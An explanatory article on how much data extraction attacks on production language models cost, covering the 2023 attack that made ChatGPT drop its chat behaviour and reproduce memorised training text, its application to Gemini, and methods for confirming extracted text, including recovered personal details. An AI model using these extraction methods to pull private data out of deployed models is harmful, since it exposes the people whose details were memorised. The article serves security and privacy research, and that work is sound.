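# Low-cost data extraction attacks: what a few hundred dollars of queries can recover from a deployed language model

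## What is a data extraction attack, and what does the attacker pay for?

A data extraction attack is an attempt to get a language model to output pieces of the text its developer trained it on. Companies sell access to their production models, whose weights and training data they keep private, through an API (a programming interface) and charge for each query. An attacker can use an ordinary customer account to send queries, then search the replies for copied text, such as a software licence or somebody's contact details. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT this way for about $200 in queries.

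That attack was untargeted, meaning the researchers took whatever training text came out. In targeted extraction, the attacker wants a particular passage, document or book. For example, a newspaper that wants to know whether a model will reproduce a particular article can't find out from 10,000 passages of other text. The two kinds of attack cost very different amounts.

### How a model comes to hold copied text

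A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Pricing*, Anthropic's price documentation for its Claude models, puts one token at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can always pick the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same prompt can produce a different reply each time.

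The probability of a whole continuation is the product of these steps. In the notation of Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, a prompt p yields a continuation y of ℓ tokens with probability

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(y_ℓ | p, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁)

The probability that a model generates a particular passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.9 at each of 50 steps will reproduce the whole passage about once in 200 attempts. At 0.5 per step the chance is below one in a thousand trillion, and at 0.99 it is about 60%. So a model that returns a particular 50-token passage with any regularity must put nearly all its probability on the right token at nearly every step, and ordinary fluency in English rarely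 produces that.

Training compares the model's predictions with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token a little more probable. Most of these adjustments blend into general knowledge of the language, but the weights encode some passages of the training text in full. This is called memorisation, and it leads the model to give those passages unusually high probability.

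Repetition in the training data is the best-documented reason that models memorise text. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026), a study of models trained on DNA sequences, summarises earlier findings by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that memorisation of text grows log-linearly with the size of the model, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt. Each tenfold increase in copies therefore adds roughly the same amount to the share that the model can reproduce. Nasr and colleagues also found more memorised text in model families that were trained for longer. Longer training is now common because it improves a model without making it larger, so a model of a given quality costs less to run.

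Repetition explains only part of memorisation. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a paper mainly about image generators, cites several studies in which rare or atypical texts turned up disproportionately often. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tracks both duplicated and rare text through the training of the open Pythia models. It calls the memorisation of duplicated text "recitation" and that of rare text "recollection". It finds that updates from other training text partly undo the memorisation of duplicated passages, which explains why those passages need so many copies to stay memorised.

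*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined 1,767 unprompted outputs of an open model called Comma, each containing a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The opening of the longest run in each output occurred a median of 25 times in that data. In 40% of cases it occurred 100 times or more, and in 18% it occurred exactly once. The 18% is probably more worrying, since text that appears in a hundred places is seldom secret.

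### When memorised text counts as extractable

Extraction means prompting a model so that it outputs memorised text exactly or almost exactly. A passage's extraction probability is the chance that a single query with a given prompt returns it. A model can memorise a passage whose extraction probability is so low that nobody could afford the queries needed to extract it.

Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. They therefore want to reserve the term "extractable" for text where there is sound evidence that the model memorised it and a fixed procedure will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries. That seems right for a discussion of cost, because without some limit on queries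 the term would include text that would take longer than the age of the universe to obtain.

Copying alone does not prove that a text was in a model's training data, because a capable assistant will repeat any text that a user pastes into the prompt. Cooper and colleagues tested this with 3,000 passages from an open model's training data and 3,000 from outside it, and the model repeated both sets at the same rate.

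The amount of text recovered also depends on whether the person prompting the model has its training data. A tester who does can prompt the model with the first part of a real passage and see whether it supplies the rest, which researchers call discoverable extraction. An outsider has to find prompts some other way, for instance by using scraps of public web text. Nasr and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, using 16,647 passages from its training data. Prompting with the true preceding text recovered 5,010 of them. The outsider's method recovered 1,799 of those 5,010, plus 618 that the tester's method had missed.

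So discoverable extraction is a fair guide to what an outsider could get, but not a strict upper limit. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the earlier test missed the 618 because it used only greedy decoding. The outsider's result also took several hundred billion tokens of output. Generating that much on a free model takes only computing time, but at ChatGPT's 2023 prices it would have cost more than half a million dollars.

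For published works, an outsider can prompt with the true preceding text, just as a tester can. Anyone who owns a copy of a novel has that text for every page after the first.

### Why fifty tokens

Researchers usually count a match as extracted training data if at least 50 consecutive tokens, about 38 words, are identical to text in the training data. Nasr and colleagues set this threshold by checking how long coincidental matches run. They compared the largest public training sets with news articles written after those sets were assembled and, leaving aside direct quotations, found no shared run longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that figure to be safe. They also required the matching text to be reasonably varied, which rules out long stretches of blank space or lists of numbers.

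The choice of a 50-token match has held up. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of an open model, OLMo 2 32B, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. When a match of only 10 tokens counted as extraction, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate, measured on the newer passages, was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore correct predictions rather than memorized text. With a 50-token match, the extraction rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate 0.04%, and the false-positive rate rested on a single passage that turned out to be contaminated with text from the training data.

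The 50-token rule tends to undercount copied text. A phone number or password is far shorter than 50 tokens, so it counts only when the model outputs it within a longer copied passage. A page of a novel with one word changed every few lines may not count at all, so studies of whole books often accept near-exact matches.

### The three parts of the bill

The attacker's first cost is the queries. Providers charge by the token, with separate rates for input (what the customer sends) and output (what the model writes back). Output tokens are more expensive, and they make up most of an untargeted attack.

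Second, the attacker has to get past refusals. A base model, trained only to continue text, will continue whatever fragment the attacker supplies. Most production models are aligned, meaning that developers have trained them further to follow instructions, hold conversations and refuse some requests. This makes extraction harder, because the chat format leads the model to start a new reply instead of continuing the fragment, and the model may also refuse to recite the text.

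Nasr and colleagues measured the effect of alignment using two related OpenAI models. When they adapted their ordinary prompting method to the chat model behind ChatGPT, only 0.02% of the output tokens were in copied runs of 50 or more tokens. The share was 0.852% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI sold for text completion. Both models cost $0.002 per 1,000 output tokens at the time, so a thousand tokens of copied text, counting repeats, cost about 23 cents from the completion model and $10 from the chat model. An attacker targeting the chat model can pay the higher price or find a way around its alignment.

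Finding a way around a model's safeguards takes skilled labour, whose cost is hard to estimate. Once someone has a method, each further use costs almost nothing until the provider blocks it. But the method may not work on other models. The one Nasr and colleagues found worked on a single production model and, as far as they could tell, on none of the others they tested, so an attacker who switched to another company's model would have had to find a new method.

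The third cost is checking which outputs are real training text. A model's invented text reads much like the training text it reproduces, and an attacker who cannot tell them apart has not recovered much. Nasr and colleagues needed three weeks on a machine with 176 processor cores to check the outputs of all the models in their study.

Published dollar figures usually cover only the queries. The $200 figure for ChatGPT is explicitly a query cost, and *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the cost of individual runs, which ranges from $1.37 to $119.97 for one novel depending on the model. These figures are a fair guide to the cost of repeating a known attack, but they are much too low as an estimate of the cost of inventing one.

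### What $200 buys, then and now

In June 2023, a month before Nasr and colleagues found their attack, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) set the price of gpt-3.5-turbo at $0.0015 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.002 per 1,000 output tokens. The sum for output is short:

$200 ÷ $0.002 × 1,000 = 100,000,000 tokens

That is about 75 million words. OpenAI reckoned the rate at roughly 700 pages per dollar, which makes 140,000 pages for $200.

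The range of prices has since widened at both ends. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most capable general model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same two prices for that company's flagship. At the low end, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a small, fast model at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The last column below assumes queries of 50 input tokens and 50 output tokens, about the size of a test for one memorised passage.

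| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Output tokens for $200 | Short queries for $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo (June 2023) | $1.50 | $2.00 | 100 million | 1.1 million |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (November 2026) | $0.10 | $0.50 | 400 million | 6.7 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | $8.00 | $40.00 | 5 million | 83,000 |

Compared with 2023, the same money therefore buys four times as much output from the cheap model and a twentieth as much from the flagship. Both companies halve their rates for customers who can wait for batched results. An attacker can usually wait, which doubles the output figures in the two 2026 rows.

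The output column excludes the price of the prompts. This hardly matters for an untargeted attack with short prompts and long replies, but it matters a good deal when an attacker sends long extracts from a book to get only the next few lines. At the 2023 rates, with 1,000 tokens in and 50 out, the prompts made up about 94% of the bill.

The amount of text in a token also varies between models. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) found that the new model split a long prompt into about 1.25 times as many tokens as its predecessor, so 400 million of its tokens hold about as much text as 320 million of the older ones. Haiku 5.5 also writes out reasoning before it answers, and customers cannot switch this off. Willison ran one drawing task at the lowest and highest reasoning effort settings, and the highest cost 36 times as much as the lowest. For a model like this, the 6.7 million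 short queries in the table are an upper limit, and the real number could be a small fraction of that.

Haiku 5.5's output costs one eightieth as much as the flagship model's, but an attacker would probably have to read more of it to find each copied passage. Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as a small model, and Nasr and colleagues found that larger models generally produced more memorised text than smaller ones.

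## What did about $200 of queries recover from ChatGPT?

The main precedent for the ChatGPT attack was a study of GPT-2, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020). The researchers generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each and recovered about 600 passages of training data, checking every one by hand. OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, so the researchers could run the model themselves without paying per token. At ChatGPT's 2023 output price, the 154 million tokens they generated would have cost about $307.

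The researchers could not look up all 600,000 samples, so they ranked them by several signs of memorisation and picked 1,800 candidates. One of the better signs was that GPT-2 predicted a passage very well but an ordinary file-compression program could not shrink it much. Such a passage was probably in the training data. The researchers then searched Google for each candidate, and GPT-2's developers compared all 1,800 with the training data. These checks confirmed 604 distinct memorised passages, about a third of the candidates. The largest group was news stories, with 109 passages, followed by log files and error reports, with 79.

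Checking by hand limited how much the study could find. Nasr and colleagues later generated a billion tokens from GPT-2, had a computer search nine terabytes of public text for matches, and found 165,628 different 50-token sequences. Much of this 270-fold increase comes from generating more than six times as much output and from counting overlapping sequences, so that one long passage counts many times. The bigger change was that automated search removed the need to choose 1,800 candidates to check, which made it practical to search everything a commercial model wrote.

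### Ordinary prompts found almost nothing

Given ordinary prompts, ChatGPT's model, gpt-3.5-turbo, copied only 0.02% of its output, compared with about 0.85% for a related model that was less heavily aligned. Nasr and colleagues measured the lower rate on 50 million tokens of output, which cost about $100 at the list price. That output contained 10,000 copied tokens, or at most 200 separate passages. Even OPT, a small open model with 1.3 billion parameters, had a higher rate (0.031%).

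This could mean that gpt-3.5-turbo had memorised very little, or that it had memorised a great deal but its alignment kept it from reproducing the text. The first would have been surprising, since memorisation tends to grow with model size and gpt-3.5-turbo performed too well to be small. An unusual prompt, which OpenAI has since blocked, made the model drop its chat behaviour, and the memorised share of its output rose about 150-fold.

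That puts the share at roughly 3%. It also cuts the price of a thousand copied tokens, counting repeats, from about $10 to about 7 cents, less than the sibling model's 23 cents.

A follow-up test measured how well alignment had hidden the memorised text. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest in the normal way. Although the model had already produced all of these passages, it completed only 3.5% of them exactly and came within a few tokens on another 4%. The sibling model completed 75% exactly.

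Since both models had memorised the same passages, the text probably came from the web text and books used in their early training, not from the examples OpenAI later used to fine-tune the chat model. The result also casts doubt on audits that rely on discoverable extraction, which would have missed more than 90% of a set of passages that gpt-3.5-turbo was known to have memorised.

### Ten thousand examples or twenty-seven thousand

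The 2023 preprint reports recovering over 10,000 unique examples for $200. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 for the same amount. Its introduction still gives the figure as "more than 10,000", which is consistent with 27,171 but oddly low.

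Neither version explains the difference. Both give the same budget, the same length for the longest passage and the same figures for how often passages recurred, so the authors probably recounted the same output rather than buying more.

The researchers may have changed what they counted as one example. The published version has a footnote, absent from the preprint, that defines a 50-token sequence as unique only if no other recovered sequence is too similar to it, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. This rule removes near-duplicates, so by itself it should lower the total. But if the researchers had previously counted whole passages and now counted 50-token sequences, a long passage could count several times and the total could rise. This explanation is a guess. The price per example is about 2 cents using the lower total and 0.7 cents using the higher one.

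Both counts include some duplicated text. The appendix to the published version lists the 100 longest passages, and four of them contain the same text about the silent film star Harry Carey.

### What was in it

Most of the recovered passages were short. Several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, or roughly 190 words, and the longest, a website's terms of service, had more than 4,000 characters. More than 93% of the passages appeared only once, and 0.05% appeared ten times or more. So few repeats showed that more text could be extracted, and the researchers estimated that they could recover about a gigabyte with a bigger budget.

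The text was a mixture of whatever is common on the web:

- boilerplate, such as alphabetical lists of countries and the copyright notices at the top of computer code
- fragments of code, most often JavaScript that had apparently slipped through when the developers cleaned the training data
- paragraphs from novels and whole poems, among them "The Raven"
- the full abstract of a paper in *Nature*, and bibliographic details of hundreds of other papers
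- web addresses containing long random strings, and one exact bitcoin address
- explicit material and text from dating sites
- contact details of dozens of people

The random strings are the best evidence of memorisation in that list, because a model has almost no chance of inventing a bitcoin address that already exists. In several other outputs, the model mixed two memorised texts, such as the wording of two common software licences.

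404 Media reported on the attack in *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* when the preprint came out. A journalist searched online for some of the passages and found them on CNN, Goodreads, Wikipedia, the programming site Stack Overflow, personal blogs and a casino wholesaler's website.

Nasr and colleagues counted a passage only when they found it in their collection of public text, so every example in the count was already public, including Poe's poem and the terms of service. An attacker who paid $200 for these passages would have had little to sell. If the model also produced private documents, the method could not identify them. The 0.7 cents is therefore the cost of showing that a model has memorised some text, and it is a poor guide to the cost of extracting private information.

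### Why this model leaked so much

Nasr and colleagues suggest several reasons, which they describe as speculation. One is that OpenAI may have trained the model on the same text many times. Good text is limited, so the longer training that is now common usually repeats it.

They checked the general idea on open models that other researchers had trained on the same kind of web text for 1 to 44 passes. They recovered a larger share of the training data from the models trained for more passes. This makes the explanation plausible for ChatGPT, but OpenAI had not published how it trained gpt-3.5-turbo, so nobody outside the company could confirm it.

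The other suggestions concern the prompt, which led the model to produce long repetitive output. When the researchers measured this in the sibling model, it could keep up some kinds of repetition for thousands of steps, but with other kinds the chance of its continuing dropped sharply quite early. That explains why the model abandoned its task, but not what it did next.

Developers prepare training text by joining many documents into one long sequence with a special marker at each boundary, and the model learns to disregard whatever came before the marker. OpenAI does not let customers insert this marker, but the researchers suspect that enough repetition has a similar effect, so that the model ignores the chat and continues as if a new document were starting.

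Their evidence comes from LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta. As the repetition went on, the model's internal signals at each position moved closer to those at its start-of-text marker. But LLaMA 7B did not output training data when it stopped repeating, which leaves half of the explanation unsupported.

Nasr and colleagues report a further difficulty in the published version, where they tried the same kind of prompt on 12 open models. All of the models abandoned the task at least some of the time, but hardly any then produced copied text. Pythia 1.4B produced copied text in fewer than 0.05% of cases, even though it abandoned the task 85% of the time. Under ordinary prompting, about 0.45% of its output tokens were copied.

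Pythia leaked far less in response to the prompt than it ordinarily does. If the prompt only returned a model to its earlier behaviour of continuing web text, Pythia should have leaked at about its ordinary rate, so something else about gpt-3.5-turbo must have mattered. Heavy memorisation is the obvious explanation, but nobody has shown that it is enough.

Later work has explained more about why models stop repeating a token than about why they then leak training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the effect in Meta's LLaMa2 to the first attention layer, which relates each token to the ones before it. That layer handles a long run of one token much as it handles the first token of a text, which fits the idea that the model processes the repetition as if a new text were starting. But this first-layer behaviour was specific to LLaMa2, some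 repeated tokens did not trigger the effect, and its link to leaked training data remains unclear.

### The same method on Gemini

Nasr and colleagues also tried the method on Gemini 1.5 Pro, then Google's latest publicly available model. They collected 3,750 replies for $113. The model stopped doing its task in 44% of them, and 0.35% of the tokens in those replies were copied from 23 training documents.

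| Method and model | Query cost | Recovered | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, gpt-3.5-turbo | about $100 | at most 200 passages | at least 50 cents |
| Unusual prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo | $200 | 27,171 examples | about 0.7 cents |
| Same method, Gemini 1.5 Pro | $113 | 23 documents | about $4.90 |

The first row follows from the 0.02% baseline and the list price for output. The other two rows differ by a factor of about 670, or about 250 if the preprint's count of 10,000 for ChatGPT is more accurate.

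The shares of output that were copied don't support the conclusion that Gemini protected its training data 670 times better than ChatGPT. About 3% of ChatGPT's output was copied, against 0.35% of Gemini's output after it broke off from its task, a factor of about nine. The factor is nearer 20 if we also count the replies in which Gemini stayed on task and assume that all replies were about equally long. The remaining factor of more than 30 must have some other explanation.

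The price of a query probably explains part of the difference. Each Gemini reply cost about 3 cents, which would have bought 15,000 tokens of output from gpt-3.5-turbo. Another part is the unit, because a single document can supply several passages and the two rows may not count the same thing. With only 23 documents, finding a few more or a few fewer would also have changed the cost of each by a dollar.

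The researchers had found their method on ChatGPT, so the Gemini figure is the cost of applying it to another company's model. Someone who spent weeks looking for a weakness in Gemini might have found a much cheaper attack, or none at all. Even on ChatGPT, changing a single word in the prompt could alter the yield more than a hundredfold. The 0.7 cents is an average over good and bad wordings.

The method did not work on GPT-4, which OpenAI was selling alongside gpt-3.5-turbo, so no budget would have recovered text from it this way. But GPT-4 had memorised text too, as the researchers showed with a different attack that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A price per example therefore applies only to one attack on one model at one date. It can fall suddenly when somebody finds a better prompt, and it can become meaningless when the provider blocks the old one.

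In the published version, Nasr and colleagues describe their attacks as costing "under $300 total", but the total is $346, made up of $200 for ChatGPT, $113 for Gemini and $33 for the fine-tuning runs. Without Gemini the sum is $233, so the phrase may date from a draft written before the Gemini experiment. The difference is minor, since $346 is still a small sum for an attack on the products of two of the world's largest AI developers.

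### What has happened since

The researchers came across the weakness on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. In early August, several other people independently noticed that the model behaved strangely when prompted in this way. Like the researchers at first, they did not realise that it was reproducing training data. Recognising this required comparing the output with a very large collection of text.

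When the preprint appeared, 404 Media tried the prompt on ChatGPT and got a refusal. In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues confirm that OpenAI has patched this particular attack, but warn that models can still break off from a task in the same general way.

No one has published how much this attack recovers from OpenAI's current models, which are several generations on from gpt-3.5-turbo. There are some results for successive Google models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, includes a test of the same kind, again with 3,750 prompts. The Gemini 2.5 models abandoned the task about 59% of the time and two smaller Gemini 2.0 models about 69% of the time, both more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the newer models abandoned it, roughly 0.2% of the text was memorised, down from 0.35% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

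Those two changes nearly cancel out. If the replies were of similar length, about 0.15% of everything Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in the test was copied, against about 0.12% for Gemini 2.5. The comparison is rough because Google could search its real training data, while Nasr and colleagues could search only public text, and a fuller search finds more copied text. So the newer models may have improved by more than this difference. Google gave no dollar cost for its test, and the $4.90 for Gemini 1.5 Pro can't be assumed to apply to Gemini 2.5, since both the price of a token and the number of distinct documents behind the copied text would have changed.

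## How can anyone tell that the output is training data, and what does checking cost?

Google could check Gemini's output against the model's training data. Outsiders, who don't have that data, need another way to tell which passages the model copied. In the attack on ChatGPT, roughly 97% of the output matched nothing in the researchers' collection of public text. Some of that was nonsense, but a model can also invent plausible names, addresses and quotations.

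An attacker can sometimes check extracted text directly, for example by dialling a phone number, but nobody can check a paragraph of someone's medical notes that way. The paragraph is of very little use to a blackmailer or a court until someone can show that it came from the training data and is not a fabrication.

### Searching nine terabytes of public text

Nasr and colleagues could not see OpenAI's training data, so they built a substitute, called a verification corpus, by merging four training sets that anyone can download: the Pile (400 gigabytes), RefinedWeb (about 1.1 terabytes), RedPajama (2.2 terabytes) and Dolma (5.6 terabytes). They then applied the 50-token rule to any text that appeared in both ChatGPT's output and the corpus.

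Reading nine terabytes from start to finish for every passage would take far too long, so the researchers built a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. The word "banana" has six, which in alphabetical order are:

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

Any string that occurs in the word begins one of these suffixes. For example, "nan" begins "nana". Because the list is sorted, a program can check the middle entry, see whether the string belongs before or after it, discard the other half and repeat. Each step halves what is left, so a search through nine trillion characters takes about 43 steps.

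The array stores only the position where each suffix starts, but it needs an entry for every position in the text, so it came to 45 terabytes, too big for the memory of one machine. The researchers split it into 32 pieces, loaded them one at a time, and checked the models' outputs against each piece.

### What the search cost

The study's three weeks of checking, on a rented 176-core Google machine, included the time spent building the array. Google Cloud's *General-purpose machine type family*, the company's price list, gave a rate of $11.643 an hour for that machine in 2026. The sum is:

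$11.643 × 24 hours × 21 days = $5,868

That is 29 times the $200 that the researchers spent on queries to ChatGPT, and it leaves out the cost of storing 45 terabytes.

A patient attacker could pay less by renting spare capacity, which cloud companies sell at a discount to customers who accept that they may lose the machine at any moment. Holori's price-comparison page *GCP c3-highmem-176 Price* listed this machine at a discounted $1.87 an hour in April 2026. Three weeks at that rate would cost $943, still nearly five times the query bill.

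Both figures overstate what it would take to check ChatGPT alone, because the three weeks covered all the models in the study and more than half of that time was spent waiting for disks. But building the array takes the same resources however many models are checked, and an attacker needs it before checking any passages.

Checking has since become cheaper. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an FM-index, a structure that biologists use to search DNA sequences. It compresses the text while keeping it searchable, so the index is 44% of the size of the text, compared with 500% for the suffix array. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors. At that rate, nine terabytes would take about ten days and fill four terabytes of disk.

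Xu and colleagues also put the index online, where anyone can search it through a web page or an API. They wanted to find out how many of the standard tests for language models had leaked onto the web, but the index can be used for other purposes. Most searches take a few seconds, so someone with a few dozen suspicious passages can check them for almost nothing.

Checking all of the output takes much longer than checking one passage. Suppose an attacker split 100 million tokens of output into 25-token pieces, so that every 50-token copy would contain at least one whole piece. Searching for all four million pieces would take 46 days at one second per search.

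### The count depends on where the checker looks

To test how much corpus size mattered, Nasr and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT count with random parts of the corpus. With only 200 gigabytes, 1/45 of the full corpus, they would have found slightly under 20% of the matches. They estimated that doubling the corpus from 9 to 18 terabytes might add another 20%.

The kind of text in a collection also matters. RefinedWeb, at more than a terabyte, contained fewer matches than the 400-gigabyte Pile, and almost all the matches in RedPajama also appeared in the other collections. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's training data was more like the Pile and Dolma than like RefinedWeb.

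To compare the corpus with the whole web, they took 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, cut them into 50-token pieces and searched Google for each piece by hand. This confirmed 150 of the outputs, while the corpus confirmed only 70. Part of the gap arises because the manual search accepted nearly exact matches, while the automatic count required exact ones. Even so, the published amount of training data extracted from ChatGPT is probably a substantial undercount, perhaps by half.

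Searching the live web can also produce false positives, because people now publish a lot of text they wrote with ChatGPT, and the text on a matching recent page could have come from the model. Any index that includes recent pages has the same problem.

### Scoring outputs by the model's confidence

An attacker can avoid most of this expense by looking for outputs that the model was unusually sure of. Carlini and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 using perplexity:

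perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th of n tokens. The perplexity is 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and it falls to 1 if every token had a probability of 1, so memorised text should score close to 1.

Memorised text tends to have low perplexity, but so does a lot of dull text. The outputs with the lowest perplexity included the numbers from 1 to 100 and phrases like "I love you" repeated over and over, which a model can predict easily without having memorised anything of interest.

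This is why the researchers also looked at how well each passage compressed. They divided the logarithm of its perplexity by its size after compression with zlib, a common file-compression program, so that repetitive text, which shrinks a great deal, scored worse. They then checked 100 high-ranking candidates for each combination of prompt and score:

| Prompt given to GPT-2 | Confirmed, ranked by perplexity alone | Confirmed, ranked by perplexity and compression |
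|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 59 |
| None, with more random choices at the start | 3 | 46 |
| Scraps of web text | 39 | 67 |

The score takes almost no computing time, but it requires the model's token probabilities. In 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo did not return these, although the related gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did. An attacker targeting gpt-3.5-turbo would probably have had to use another model's probabilities instead.

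The score also did less well on ChatGPT. Nasr and colleagues report confirming just over 30% of the best-scoring outputs through web search and 15% through the nine-terabyte corpus. They describe this as high precision, which seems generous when more than two-thirds of the selected outputs had no confirmed source. It is also hard to tell how much the score helped, because web search had confirmed about 30% of all 494 hand-checked outputs.

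The compression score in the GPT-2 study would be of limited use to someone looking for secrets, because it mostly picked out common text such as news headlines and licences. Only one of its finds was a string of random characters like those used in keys and identifiers. Comparing GPT-2 with two smaller versions found 13 such strings in one case and 10 in the other.

### Newer scores do little better

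Membership inference means deciding, from a model's behaviour, whether a text was in its training data. Researchers have proposed many scores for this since 2020. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tests eleven of them on an open model, GPT-Neo 1.3B.

Researchers gave a model the first 50 tokens of 1,000 passages that each occurred once in its training data, and generated 20 candidate continuations for each. They then used each of eleven scores to pick the candidate most likely to be the real continuation. The pick was exactly right for 50.8% of the passages when the score was the model's plain confidence, and for 51.0% with the best of the other ten scores. On a larger model, GPT-J 6B, the figures were 70.6% and 70.8%. The gains were small partly because no score can pick the correct continuation if it isn't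 among the 20 candidates.

About half of the attacker's best guesses were therefore wrong. Al Sahili and colleagues next used the scores to decide which guesses to keep. At a setting that let through 5% of the wrong guesses, filtering by the best score kept 41% of the right ones, and filtering by plain confidence kept 37%. Out of 1,000 guesses, filtering by the best score would leave about 208 right and 25 wrong. Nearly 90% of the remaining guesses would be right, but the attacker would have discarded about three-fifths of the right ones.

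This trade-off gets much worse when real copies are rare. Suppose only 3 in 100 outputs were copies, roughly the share of copied text in ChatGPT's output, and the filter made errors at the same rates. Out of 10,000 outputs, it would keep 123 of the 300 copies and 485 of the other 9,700, so about four in five of the passages it kept would not be copies. A filter like this is probably most useful for reducing the number of passages to look up.

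### Setting the threshold with text the model has not seen

Whichever score they use, attackers and researchers have to decide how high it must be to indicate training data. Cooper and colleagues argue that setting this threshold requires a matched comparison, in which the same test is run on similar text that the model cannot have seen.

One earlier method treats a quotation as memorised if a computer search can find a prompt, shorter than the quotation, that makes the model output it. This works on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues found that it also works with a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. Success with the Gretzky line is therefore not evidence of memorisation.

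Their own procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect the passages to be tested and a set of controls, which are passages from the same kind of source, in the same format and of the same length, that were not in the training data.
2. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, α, before looking at any scores.
3. Prompt the model in the same way for every passage and control, and score the results in the same way.
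4. Rank the N controls by score and take the K-th highest as the threshold, where K is α × (N + 1), rounded down.
5. Claim memorisation only for passages that score above the threshold.

With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, K is 50. If the model never saw the tested passage, the passage's score is like one more draw from the same pool as the controls, so it is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 ranks. Its chance of beating the 50th-highest control is 50 in 5,001, or about 1%. The lowest false-positive rate that 5,000 controls can support is 1 in 5,001, or about 0.02%.

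Short matches do badly on this test. In the Wikipedia result for OLMo 2 32B, which relied on it, about 24% of the apparent ten-token extractions were false positives. A study that tested only training passages would have counted those as memorised. The comparison shows how many matches were false, but not which ones.

Longer matches are rarer but provide better evidence. Cooper and colleagues also scored each continuation by its exact probability and held false positives to about 0.1%. After subtracting those, they could show memorisation for 2.64% of the passages using 50-token continuations, but only 1.06% using ten-token ones. Unseen ten-token continuations are often so predictable that, at a strict setting, a passage needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, while a probability below one in 100,000 was enough for 50 tokens.

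The method depends on good controls, which can be hard to find. A recent *Hunger Games* novel should be a fair control for the first book in the series, but it repeatedly quotes "The Raven", which the model had certainly seen. The researchers had to find and remove such quotations. Any left in would raise the threshold, so the test would miss some memorised text but would not produce extra false claims. A Sherlock Holmes story has no ideal control, because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and there will be no new stories by him.

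A passage that falls below the threshold may still be memorised, because a different prompt might have made the model produce it. The false-positive rate applies to each passage separately, so testing a million passages that were not in the training data at a rate of 0.02% should produce about 200 false positives.

Matched comparisons cost little compared with a suffix array. At the November 2026 price of OpenAI's flagship model, 5,000 controls with 50 input and 50 output tokens each would add about $12, though choosing the controls takes most of the work.

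### Private text is the hardest to confirm

A verification corpus can confirm only text that is already public. Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs for what looked like personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and looked those up in their corpus. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% contained real ones. The other 14% may have held made-up details, details from public pages that the corpus lacked, or private information, and searching the corpus could not show which.

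Matched comparisons mainly help people who already have the text. A hospital that feared a model had trained on its records could compare them with newer records of the same kind. An outsider who finds one paragraph of medical notes in a model's output has no such records.

The remaining check is the model's confidence, which doesn't require a public copy of the text. Al Sahili and colleagues tested it using emails from the energy company Enron as a stand-in for private text. They further trained two small open models on the emails, including 2,000 that contained phone numbers, and prompted each model with the text before the number. When a phone number had appeared only once in this extra training, the models gave the exact number in 34% and 45% of cases.

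Confidence was a good guide to which answers were right. When one right and one wrong answer were paired at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 91% of the time in both models. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the models had just trained on the emails and the attacker knew the words leading up to each number. An outsider querying a production model would rarely have either advantage.

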